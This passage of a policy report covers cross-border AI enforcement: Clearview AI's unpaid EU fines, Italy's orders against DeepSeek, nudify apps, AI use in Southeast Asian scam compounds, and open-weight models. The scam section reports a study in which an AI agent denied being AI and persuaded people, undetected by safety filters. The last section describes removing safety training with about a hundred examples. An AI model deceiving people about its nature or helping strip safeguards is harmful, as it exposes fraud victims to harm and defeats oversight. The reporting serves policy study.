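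Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little evidence of companies avoiding the AI Act, which was still new. They rely partly on precedents from other fields. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research, and seed producers used radiation and chemicals to develop crops that fell outside EU rules on genetic modification. These examples make avoidance of the AI Act plausible but do not show how common it will be.

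### From copyright to safety

Safety duties are easier to enforce than copyright duties when a model crosses a border. The harm to Getty came from the copying, and the judge held that the finished model did not contain a copy. A dangerous capability, by contrast, is part of the model. If a model can help people break into computer networks, it can do so in London whether its developer trained it in Virginia or Osaka. A regulator there can test for this ability without knowing where the model was trained.

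The EU's duties for the most capable models likewise don't depend on where they were trained. The duties also cover access over the internet, so a company cannot avoid them by keeping the model on foreign servers, as Stability did with DreamStudio. A safety law that applied only to imported model files would not cover such access.

Some dangers arise before a company sells anything. Thieves may steal a model from the laboratory, or an AI agent may attack outside computers during internal tests. A rule for these dangers has to cover training and testing. If the rule applied only to work done inside the country, the regulator might have to prove from the developer's own records where a training run took place. Getty failed to prove this, despite access to internal documents and a chance to question Stability's witnesses in court.

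A government could spare its regulator this task by requiring its own companies to keep records of their training runs abroad, but it could hardly demand such records from a foreign developer that sells nothing in its market.

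## Clearview AI, DeepSeek and undressing apps: enforcing rules against operators abroad

A country's law may apply to a foreign company that has no assets there to seize. Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face searches to police forces, has no known office or assets in the European Union. Between 2022 and 2024, four EU privacy regulators imposed penalties on it totaling €95.7 million, and there is no sign that it has paid any of them.

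Clearview's software collects pictures of faces from public websites. An algorithm converts each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers describing its geometry. When a customer uploads a photograph, the system returns images with similar vectors, along with links to the pages they came from. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

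The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data and gives extra protection to biometric data such as facial vectors. It applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The EU thus claims jurisdiction based on effects on people in its territory. The regulators found that Clearview had no legal basis for its database because it had not asked the people pictured for consent.

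### The fines against Clearview

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, publishes notices of their decisions. Its *Facial recognition* (2022) covers the Italian fine, and its *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) covers the Greek one.

| Country | Date of decision | Penalty | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | No |
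| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Under appeal |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | No |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million | No |
| France | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the earlier order | No |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | No |

*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had not paid "a single euro" in fines. *60 miliard tváří*, a June 2026 article on the Czech site Lupa.cz, found no evidence of a later payment. Regulators in Austria and Hamburg also ruled against the company but did not fine it.

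The Greek regulator could not deliver its decision to Clearview. Greece's foreign ministry tried to serve the papers through the consulate in New York, but according to a consular document from September 2024, no Clearview representative came to collect them. Italy's attempt through its own consulate also went unanswered. The GDPR required Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU to receive such papers, and the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists its failure to do so as a separate violation.

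Even if the fine had been delivered, collecting it would still have been a problem. Solomon reported that a 2021 study for the EDPB warned that many countries, including the United States, do not treat foreign administrative penalties as binding. Without a treaty, the Greek tax authority cannot ask an American one to collect the money. A Greek official told the newsroom that the regulator had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic weight and did not expect payment.

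Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, said in 2025 that he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially. He hoped that a US judge could then order the company to cooperate (Biometric Update, *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*, 2025).

Clearview denies that EU regulators have any authority over it. After the Dutch fine, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU. He called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024). A company doesn't need customers in the EU to fall under the GDPR, but so far he has been right that the decision is unenforceable.

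### The British ruling on jurisdiction

Clearview ignored the EU regulators but appealed the British fine. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators' decisions, ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had no power to impose it. The tribunal accepted that the searches were connected with monitoring people in Britain, but held that the law did not cover processing done for Clearview's customers, which were foreign police and security agencies.

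The ICO appealed, and on 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal decided that the ICO did have jurisdiction. According to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the judges held that the GDPR's exclusion for activities "outside the scope of Union law" covers only matters over which EU member states have kept control for themselves. A private company doesn't qualify for the exclusion merely because its customers are foreign state bodies.

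The judges also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly. A company can monitor people by automatically collecting, sorting and storing their data for possible later use, even if no human watches them. The law also covers processing "related to" monitoring by somebody else, so Clearview would be covered even if only its police customers did the monitoring. An AI company that builds a database abroad therefore cannot avoid British law by leaving the surveillance to its clients.

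The Upper Tribunal sent the question of whether the fine was justified back to the First-tier Tribunal, and in December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The parties dispute whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it, according to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026). The charity Privacy International, which supports the ICO, argues that only governments can claim such an exemption. If the judges decide that Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, its whole appeal fails.

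*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview told the court an order to delete data could end its business. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had earlier said that the company could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not reveal a person's residence or citizenship. If that is true, one country's deletion order would threaten the entire database. But even if the ICO wins, it would still have to make a company in New York comply, the same problem the Greeks have.

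Canadian courts have also agreed that privacy law covers Clearview. In February 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld an order against the company, even though Clearview had already stopped doing business in the province, according to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026).

### Going after the directors

The Dutch regulator has investigated whether it can fine Clearview's managers personally. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, told NL Times that directors are liable if they know about a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so. Years of official decisions make it hard for them to claim they did not know. The regulator has kept almost all details of the inquiry secret. It has also asked Dutch lawmakers to consider criminal penalties.

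In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with prosecutors in Vienna. Austria punishes some data protection offences with up to a year in prison, and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures that are unavailable to the regulators who issued the fines. Managers could be arrested if they travelled to Europe. Personal liability is therefore more promising than another fine, since a director may want to visit Europe even if the company has no assets there. By June 2026 no charges had been reported, and it is still hard to enforce the law against an American director who stays at home.

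### DeepSeek and the Italian order

DeepSeek could lose users in Europe because it offers a chatbot directly to the public. On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The two Chinese companies that run the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January restricted their use of Italian users' data.

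DeepSeek's answer was weak because a company doesn't need an Italian office to offer a service to Italians. According to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*, the Garante applied the same test in July 2026 to Character.AI, an American chatbot company with no EU office. The Garante found that the GDPR applied because people in Italy could use the service and it was available in Italian.

The order was only partly effective. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, Reuters reported, which stopped most new downloads. But the service itself stayed accessible, and Xataka On's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek* noted that it was unclear how Italy would carry out the ban. When the Garante acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI itself withdrew the product. If a company denies being subject to an order, the order has no such effect unless officials also make app stores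 or internet providers act.

A second Italian regulator, the competition authority, made narrower demands of DeepSeek and got further. It investigated the company for failing to warn users that its chatbot can invent false information, and closed the case on 16 December 2025 after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments. Under these commitments, which Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes, DeepSeek had 90 days to add a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type. It also promised to work on reducing the false information the chatbot produces.

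DeepSeek had denied operating in Italy, yet it was promising an Italian authority that it would change its service for Italian users. The promise would have made little sense if the January order had kept Italians out. The commitments were also cheap, since a banner costs almost nothing, whereas moving Italian users' data out of China would have been expensive.

Other countries' responses varied, according to Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), which reproduces a Reuters list. French and Dutch privacy regulators began asking questions in January 2025. In June a German data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. The Czech government banned the service from public administration in July, and the Netherlands barred its civil servants from using the app. These staff bans protect government data but not ordinary users. The list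 runs to January 2026 and includes no European fines.

South Korea had the same kind of leverage as Italy but obtained more from DeepSeek, which accepted that Korean rules applied to it. In February 2025 the company acknowledged that it had not taken some of the country's data protection rules into account, and new downloads stopped. The service became available again at the end of April.

### Apps that make fake nudes

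Undressing apps, also called "nudify" apps, use AI to turn ordinary photos of real people into fake nudes. Their victims include schoolgirls whose classmates uploaded pictures taken from social media. In July 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 such websites and estimated that they had a combined 18.5 million or so visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year in total.

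The names and headquarters of Clearview and DeepSeek are public, but the owners of ClothOff, one of the best-known undressing apps, were anonymous until journalists investigated. In 2024, the Guardian linked the app to people in Belarus and traced payments to a London company that seemed to exist mainly on paper. A lawsuit filed in the United States in October 2025 names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands. This structure resembles the chain of firms in Nussbaum's invented example.

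The plaintiff in that lawsuit is a New Jersey teenager. Lawyers from a Yale Law School clinic represent her and are asking the court to shut the service down. In January 2026 they were still trying to serve notice on the defendants, the same obstacle that Greece met with Clearview. By then, Italy's Garante had issued an order against ClothOff similar to the one against DeepSeek.

Lawsuits have worked better against operators in countries with functioning courts. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing websites, including companies registered in the United States, Britain and Estonia. By June 2025 ten of the sites had closed or become inaccessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. The other sites could keep serving customers elsewhere if they blocked Californians.

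The same displacement happened in Australia. In November 2025, a British company withdrew several popular undressing sites from the country after a formal warning from its online safety regulator. Australians gained some protection, but people in other countries could still use the sites, including to make images of Australians.

### App stores, payment firms and web hosts

A regulator that cannot find an app's owner can put pressure on the app stores, web hosts and payment companies the app depends on, which usually have offices, lawyers and other customers to protect. Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of the 85 undressing sites, and that 54 let users sign in with a Google account. A few American companies could therefore disrupt most of this market.

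App stores have acted unevenly. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported 55 undressing apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, although both companies' rules prohibit such material. Apple said it had removed 28 of them, and Google said it had suspended several. The stores can remove these apps within days, but here they acted only after the watchdog's report. By then, ClothOff was no longer in either store but was still available on the web and through a messaging service.

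Operators abroad are also vulnerable to losing their advertising. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company behind the undressing service CrushAI to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its advertising checks. Researchers had traced most of the service's visitors to Meta's platforms, so losing the adverts would hurt it more than an unpaid fine.

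In August 2025, attorneys general from 47 American states and territories asked payment companies to stop serving sellers of fake intimate images. Payment companies can refuse a business wherever it is registered. Some operators hide what they sell from these companies or switch to cryptocurrency, but both tactics make buying harder for casual customers.

Losing a supplier can force a service to close. MrDeepfakes, the largest website for fake pornography of celebrities, survived years of condemnation but shut down in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn and that it had lost data as a result. The same may not hold for smaller sites, which can more easily rebuild with another host.

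Intermediaries are less useful against Clearview because it doesn't sell through an app store, and its customers are government agencies that pay by contract. The Dutch regulator instead warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using the service. According to Solomon, Clearview no longer seems to be openly accessible from the EU. This may keep European police from using it, but the company can still collect Europeans' photos from the internet while based in New York. Cutting off customers would not stop the harm as it does with an undressing app, because much of the harm happens when Clearview collects the pictures.

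Intermediaries also act in their own interests. Apple and Google can remove a chatbot from a country's app store at a regulator's request, but no court then checks whether the request was lawful. The German request about DeepSeek concerned an app many people were using for ordinary purposes, so a mistake would do more harm than with an app whose only use is to make fake nudes.

### Rules, means or will at home

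The United States could discipline Clearview because the company, its managers and its money are there. Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act, for example, already lets people sue companies that collect their face geometry without permission. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to reach a settlement in 2022 under which Clearview stopped supplying its database to most private companies in the United States and added protections for Illinois residents.

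Other plaintiffs sought money from Clearview, but a mediator agreed that it could not pay the large sum they first demanded without risking bankruptcy. They instead accepted the value of a 23 percent stake in the company, according to Legal Newsline's *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed*. In July 2026 an appeals court cancelled the deal. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* explains that people from states with strong privacy laws stood to receive up to ten times as much as the rest of the class, and that the two groups needed separate representatives.

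Clearview has limited wealth, so even if American courts agreed to enforce the European fines, €95.7 million might bankrupt the company before the regulators received much of it. An enforceable order to delete the data would do more for the people in the pictures, provided the database was not sold to someone else.

The federal government has little reason to help with such an order, because it is one of Clearview's customers. Solomon reports about $9 million in federal contracts and names US Immigration and Customs Enforcement among the company's main clients. The Trump administration also opposes European penalties on American technology firms. The United States has the means to act and some relevant rules, but it mainly lacks the will to use them.

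China also has data protection law and powerful regulators. But Italy objected partly to DeepSeek storing data in China, which the Chinese government has no reason to discourage, so Italy had to rely on DeepSeek's wish to keep its European users.

Undressing apps have operated from countries with different weaknesses. Belarus has police and courts, but Western investigators can expect little cooperation from them. The British Virgin Islands register many companies whose business takes place elsewhere. Britain has capable regulators, but until recently its law did not forbid selling an undressing tool. In November 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom, fined the operator of one such site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, because that was the duty it could enforce. The following month the government announced a plan to ban the tools themselves, which it can do without another country's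 help.

An operator may also leave once its home state has the rules and the will to enforce them. PimEyes, a face-search site with Polish founders, sells a service like Clearview's to anyone who pays about €30 a month. According to Lupa.cz, the business moved to the Seychelles and Belize, apparently to escape EU and US jurisdiction. PimEyes disputes that it has anything to escape, saying it compares images without processing biometric data. If Lupa.cz is right about the motive, this is a case of regulatory flight by an AI company. PimEyes could move because it is small and does not need a frontier developer's chips, but it still needs payments from the public.

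## Scam compounds in Southeast Asia and their use of AI

Scam compounds are guarded sites where criminal groups make workers defraud people in other countries over the internet. Most industrial-scale compounds are in the border regions of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Fraud is illegal in all three countries, so the syndicates needed places where the police stayed away or took bribes.

*Inflection Point*, an April 2025 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), described these groups moving into remote and poorly prepared parts of the region and beyond it, according to the press release in Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*. UNODC saw this partly as ordinary growth and partly as a hedge against future crackdowns. Its next assessment, in July 2026, described formerly separate gangs sharing infrastructure much like a corporate franchise, according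 to JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026).

### Inside the compounds

Survivors told the UN human rights office (OHCHR) about "immense" sites, some larger than 500 acres, with barbed wire, armed guards, dormitories, supermarkets and casinos. According to OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), recruits typically answered an advertisement for a well-paid job and had their passports taken on arrival. They worked 16 hours a day or more, and managers tortured people who missed their targets. Some workers knew they would be committing fraud, but few expected to be locked in.

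Many compounds are in special economic zones, areas where governments relax rules to attract investors. New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this deregulation made the zones ideal for criminal networks.

In romance baiting, one of the most damaging frauds, a worker contacts strangers through dating profiles or "wrong number" texts and spends weeks or months winning their trust. A senior colleague then persuades the victim to invest on a fake cryptocurrency platform, which shows invented profits and often pays out small sums at first. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficked workers, and mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They found that 87 percent of its staff did the early, text-based work of finding and befriending victims. The other 13 percent took the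 money, laundered it and ran the operation.

### Who protects them

In Myanmar, compounds grew up along the Thai border under the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with the army that now calls itself the Karen National Army. The United States sanctioned the militia and its leader, Saw Chit Thu, in May 2025, and in September it sanctioned nine people who operated in the town of Shwe Kokko under the militia's protection.

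The alleged protectors of Cambodia's scam compounds include politicians. The US has sanctioned two serving senators, Ly Yong Phat in September 2024 and Kok An in April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image*. The US Treasury accused Kok An's network of running scam centres in casinos and converted office parks. In September 2026 some members of Congress called for sanctions on 26 more people, including the interior minister and a cousin of the prime minister. Neither senator has faced prosecution, so no Cambodian court has tested the accusations against them.

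The best-known site in Laos is the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone. The US, Britain and Canada sanctioned people linked to activities there in December 2023.

Survivors also described corruption at lower levels. Immigration officers picked them out of airport queues, and police entered the compounds to collect money from managers. Operators learned of raids in advance and moved their workers to other buildings. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, found that scam centres thrive when corruption reaches senior politicians. Officials may then act as "licensors" who permit well-connected operators and shut down the others. A raid is therefore weak evidence that a government has turned against the industry, since officials may only be removing a protected operator's competitor.

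### Counting workers and takings

Nobody can count the workers in scam compounds directly, and governments rarely screen those who leave. OHCHR estimated in August 2023 that compounds held 220,000 forced labourers in Cambodia and Myanmar. Most later reports use a figure of about 300,000, which comes from the United States Institute of Peace's *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024).

The best-known estimates of how much the scammers steal come from the same institute. According to USAGM's *Southeast Asia scam centers swindle billions*, the institute's researchers estimated that 305,000 scammers in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos stole $39 billion a year, and that half a million scammers worldwide stole $63.9 billion. Both estimates work out to almost exactly $350 per scammer per day, every day of the year. The researchers therefore seem to have multiplied a headcount by a fixed rate. If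 so, a headcount that is a third too high would make the estimate of stolen money a third too high as well.

The rate is plausible. OHCHR interviewed a Bangladeshi man whose contract required him to make $200,000 in 18 months, or about $365 a day. But a Thai survivor reported a target of $9,500 a day, and neither target shows how much the workers actually brought in.

Later reports repeat these numbers in ways that make them look like independent findings. OHCHR puts the industry's annual global profits at about $64 billion, citing the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Compound crime* (2025). The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* gives the same figure as the money stolen worldwide by syndicates in Southeast Asia, citing the Institute of Peace. A higher figure of $43.8 billion is also in circulation for the three Mekong countries. The U.S.-China Economic and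 Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) equates it to about 40 percent of their combined official economic output, though much of the money probably leaves the region.

UNODC (2024) put scam victims' losses in East and Southeast Asia at $18 billion to $37 billion in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 was $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, according to Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026). Scams have probably grown a great deal, but the two estimates may not cover the same countries, and some of the losses are unrelated to compounds. Americans lost about $10 billion in 2024 to scams based in the region.

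Even the share of the industry in Southeast Asia is uncertain. OHCHR wrote that 74 percent of all scam compounds were in the Mekong area. Its source, INTERPOL (2025), had said that 74 percent of trafficking victims were taken to Southeast Asia, a figure based on the notices that police forces file with INTERPOL. Countries that file few notices would hardly appear in that figure.

### What AI contributes

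Gressel and colleagues give the best direct evidence of how compounds use AI. They began asking about it in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Thirty described using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach it. Managers feared surveillance by the Chinese government and told workers to avoid Chinese models.

Workers copied text in and out of ChatGPT, mainly to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian, rewrite rough drafts in a chosen style, such as that of an "upper-class professional", and get suggested replies to victims' messages.

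Workers also routinely used face-swapping software, which replaces the caller's face with the invented character's, in brief video calls meant to prove the character was real. In September 2026, police in Phnom Penh let journalists test image-manipulation software after an operation against scam centres. INTERPOL has received reports of trafficked workers using AI-altered sexual images to blackmail people who would not invest.

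Compounds still hire real people for video calls. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes an October 2026 Telegram advertisement for a "model" to work nights in Pakistan for $4,000 to $5,000 a month. A security analyst who has reviewed thousands of such advertisements said it fitted the pattern for romance scams. Syndicates would be unlikely to pay that much if software could handle every call. Scammers also still use paper. *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (Marketplace, 2026) found stacks of call scripts and handwritten notes in offices that scammers had left early that year.

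Fewer than 35 percent of the insiders described more ambitious uses, such as having a model write opening messages or letting one worker chat with many victims at once. None reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. They said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to the models. The interviews ended in 2025, and models have since become much more capable, so this may have changed. The sample came from charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so its percentages can't be applied to the whole industry.

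Many of the more dramatic claims are based on counts of online mentions. UNODC's widely quoted 600 percent rise in deepfakes was a rise in mentions of deepfake-related content in the first half of 2024, according to TechRadar's *UN warns massive billion-dollar fraud networks are on the rise*. Silicon Republic's *Southeast Asian criminal groups run amok on Telegram, UN says* describes a count of keywords in Telegram forums. People who mention a tool may be selling it, asking about it or complaining that it does not work.

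INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) says that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud, a figure from Chainalysis, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing services. Richer gangs are probably more likely to buy AI tools, so the tools may not explain the difference. INTERPOL also says that criminals can clone a voice from ten seconds of audio, based on a security company's account of what online markets offer. Cloned voices may be common in compounds, but the insider interviews describe face-swapping in much more detail.

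### Would the business exist without AI?

The compounds were already enormous before they began using language models. INTERPOL has tracked them since 2022, and OHCHR published its estimate of 220,000 forced labourers in August 2023. According to the insiders, language models became the main tool for writing messages only in 2024. The business would therefore exist without AI, though it would reach fewer victims who speak languages the workers don't.

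AI could matter more if it let syndicates do without compounds. Gressel and colleagues tested this with 22 volunteers, who each chatted for a week with a person and, without knowing it, an AI agent built on commercial models. They trusted the AI more, and 46 percent installed a harmless app when it asked them to, compared with 18 percent when the person asked.

In a group of 22, that is a difference of about six people. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and violent managers. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps. Still, the experiment covered the stage that employs most of a compound's workers, and the AI did at least as well as an amateur. A single instruction made the models deny being AI. Three widely used safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, because each message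 looked like ordinary friendliness.

Police raids make automation more attractive to scam syndicates because software doesn't need dormitories or guards. OpenAI could try to block the syndicates' accounts, but they could switch to models they can download and run themselves.

### Raids, sanctions and arrests

In early 2025 Thailand cut electricity, internet and fuel supplies to compounds across its border with Myanmar. About 7,000 people left the compounds in just over two weeks that February. Operators in the region adapted by switching to Starlink, a satellite internet service, according to The Star's *UN sounds alarm on scam expansion* (2025). In October 2025 a raid on KK Park, one of the best-known compounds near Myawaddy, Myanmar, reportedly led to the release of more than 1,000 people in one day.

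In September 2025, a Chinese court in Wenzhou sentenced 28 people, 11 of them to death, for their part in scam operations in Kokang, in northern Myanmar.

In October 2025 the US and Britain imposed the largest sanctions, on 146 targets linked to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. American prosecutors indicted its founder, Chen Zhi, and the US government seized 127,000 bitcoins, worth about $14 billion. The US also cut off Huione, a Cambodian financial group accused of laundering scam money, from the US financial system. Cambodia later revoked Huione's licence. It also arrested Chen but sent him to China, out of reach of the American court. AsiaNews (2026) reported in June that Tokyo police had arrested Hu Shi, thought to be one of the Prince Group's top executives, who had been seeking permanent residency in Japan.

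Cambodia had begun a nationwide campaign against the compounds in July 2025, and it stepped this up in early 2026. In August 2026 it declared that none remained. The government's claims are hard to reconcile with outside counts, or even with each other:

| Who counted | When published | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | June 2026 | 86 compounds identified by April, up from 53 a year earlier; authorities had intervened at 24 |
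| Cambodian government | August 2026 | More than 700 compounds shut |
| Cambodian government | October 2026 | 86 compounds dismantled; nearly 450 cases sent to court |
| CyberScamMonitor, a watchdog | November 2026 | At least 182 confirmed sites; evidence of about 300 |

The total in CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026) probably includes small premises that Amnesty would not call compounds. Amnesty's higher total in 2026 may partly reflect better detection, but Amnesty also found operations splitting into smaller sites, some in residential areas, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026).

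The campaign did close large sites. At one compound in the southeast, Marketplace saw rows of empty desks, and the government said it had collected 3,700 computers and 11,000 phones there. But Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* reports that tens of thousands of former workers ended up on the streets, and that a government ban on housing them forced some to sleep outside. Hundreds were still stranded nearly a year later.

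### Where the operations went

Seong Jae Shin, a UNODC analyst, said of the raided centres, "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." Some moved into villas, where police have more trouble finding them, and others left the country. Le lists Myanmar, Vietnam, Timor-Leste and Pakistan among the places where the industry is regrouping, and Marketplace adds Sri Lanka and Madagascar.

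The best evidence that scam operations have moved from Cambodia comes from Madagascar, because investigators there traced individual people. Three Brazilians told them that they had worked in a Cambodian compound until their bosses moved them to the capital, Antananarivo, in May 2026. An FBI court document attributes the move partly to police action in Cambodia and partly to the country's armed conflict with Thailand, according to IANS's *Chinese scam networks shift operations from Cambodia to Madagascar amid crackdown*.

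Raids do not fully explain the syndicates' expansion abroad. US officials believe that the Malaysian accused of running one of the Madagascan operations set up there in early 2025, months before Cambodia's national campaign began. He had first visited in 2024. This fits UNODC's view that syndicates were opening branches abroad as insurance.

In October 2026, Chiang Rai Times' *Myanmar Military Takes Down Chinese Scam Call Center* reported that gangs were also moving within Myanmar, from the border town of Tachileik to Mong Hsat, an area under the influence of the United Wa State Army, an ethnic armed group. A raid that month led to 99 arrests in a tin-roofed building with 13 computers, 193 phones and two Starlink receivers, a site that costs little to replace.

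The displaced groups have lost equipment and workers. They have also become smaller and less visible, which should raise their costs. But UNODC's loss estimates show no sign that victims were better off by the end of 2025. Annual figures will not reflect the 2026 closures until next year.

### Lacking means and lacking will

A lack of oversight capacity, such as police funding and training, does not explain Cambodia's scam compounds well on its own. The government denied the scale of the industry for years and then emptied many of the largest compounds within about a year, apparently with the police it already had. Between the denials and the clearances, the torture and death of a South Korean student caused an international outcry, and the US indicted Chen Zhi and imposed sanctions.

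Pressure has not yet reached the compounds' most powerful patrons. Ly Yong Phat has kept his senate seat for more than two years under American sanctions. Chhay Sinarith, the minister in charge of the campaign, says that suspicion alone can't justify enforcement and that thorough investigations take time. A criminal conviction does require more proof than a sanctions listing, but Cambodia has sent hundreds of lesser cases to court in the meantime, so the delay looks selective. Sanctions on named people also hurt the country much less than financial blacklisting would.

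Japan is paying for an INTERPOL project to train police in ten Southeast Asian countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, to detect AI-made images and recordings. This could help an honest investigator, but not if a colleague warns the compound before a raid. Outside money might do more good if it went to the journalists and charities that expose the compounds. OHCHR reports that cuts in development funding have closed independent news outlets in the region and made this work more difficult.

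Laos also seems able to enter its compounds. Between September 2022 and December 2024, 6,364 people were removed from the Golden Triangle zone, but only 25 were formally recognized as trafficking victims. The US State Department reported in 2025 that Laos, like Cambodia and Myanmar, had not prosecuted compound operators or owners. The 2023 sanctions did not lead to any such prosecution in Laos during the period the report covered, and there is less evidence of change there than in Cambodia.

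Myanmar's central government can't easily police territory that the United Wa State Army controls, and training would not change that. On the Thai border, however, a militia allied with Myanmar's army profited from the compounds. Action there followed pressure from China and Thailand, which control much of what the border areas need. The two countries also set up a joint mechanism with Myanmar to coordinate raids, but operators found new sites faster than the three governments could close old ones.

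Madagascar is the clearest case of a government using outside help that it needed. In August and September 2026, it worked with the US Justice Department to dismantle 13 compounds. American officials seized about $52 million in cryptocurrency in a single day, and Madagascar sent 148 Chinese suspects to China. But in August, 11 of the Chinese suspects walked out of prison, and the resulting scandal reached the head of the prison service. Foreign investigators can find compounds and freeze money within weeks, but they can't prevent bribery in the prisons where suspects are held.

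## Open-weight models that can be run and altered in any country

A developer that sells access to a model keeps the model file on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse, block accounts and withdraw the product. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for every customer in one evening. A developer that publishes an open-weight model permanently gives up these powers, because people can copy the file, run it on private machines and pass it on.

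A developer can lawfully publish a model's weights in one country and a hacker can download them in another, so the hacker no longer depends on a government that will shelter the developer.

Most people download open-weight models for ordinary reasons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that users can keep their data on their own machines and that no provider can change or withdraw the model they rely on. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

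### What it takes to train, alter and run one

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is one of the most capable open-weight models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion of them for each piece of text, according to NVIDIA (2026). The file is about 1.4 terabytes.

Training a model like this takes a large cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). K3 probably needed no more than that. At the speed assumed earlier for a B200 chip, the 2,300 chips that INF Tech rented in Indonesia would take about 16 weeks to perform that many operations.

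Altering a finished model takes far less computation than training one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with roughly one hundred examples. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If each example has 1,000 tokens and the software goes through the set ten times, altering K3 this way would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so K3 would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to use the 100 million tokens that AISI allows a model in a simulated attack.

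| Task | Operations | Time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on the scale of the largest Chinese runs | 2 × 10²⁵ | 88 years |
| Run K3 for 100 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 48 minutes |
| Alter K3 with 100 examples | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 90 seconds |

The two shorter times are lower limits, because chips handling such a large model spend much of their time moving data. At one percent of the assumed speed, altering K3 would take less than three hours and the simulated attack would take a little over three days.

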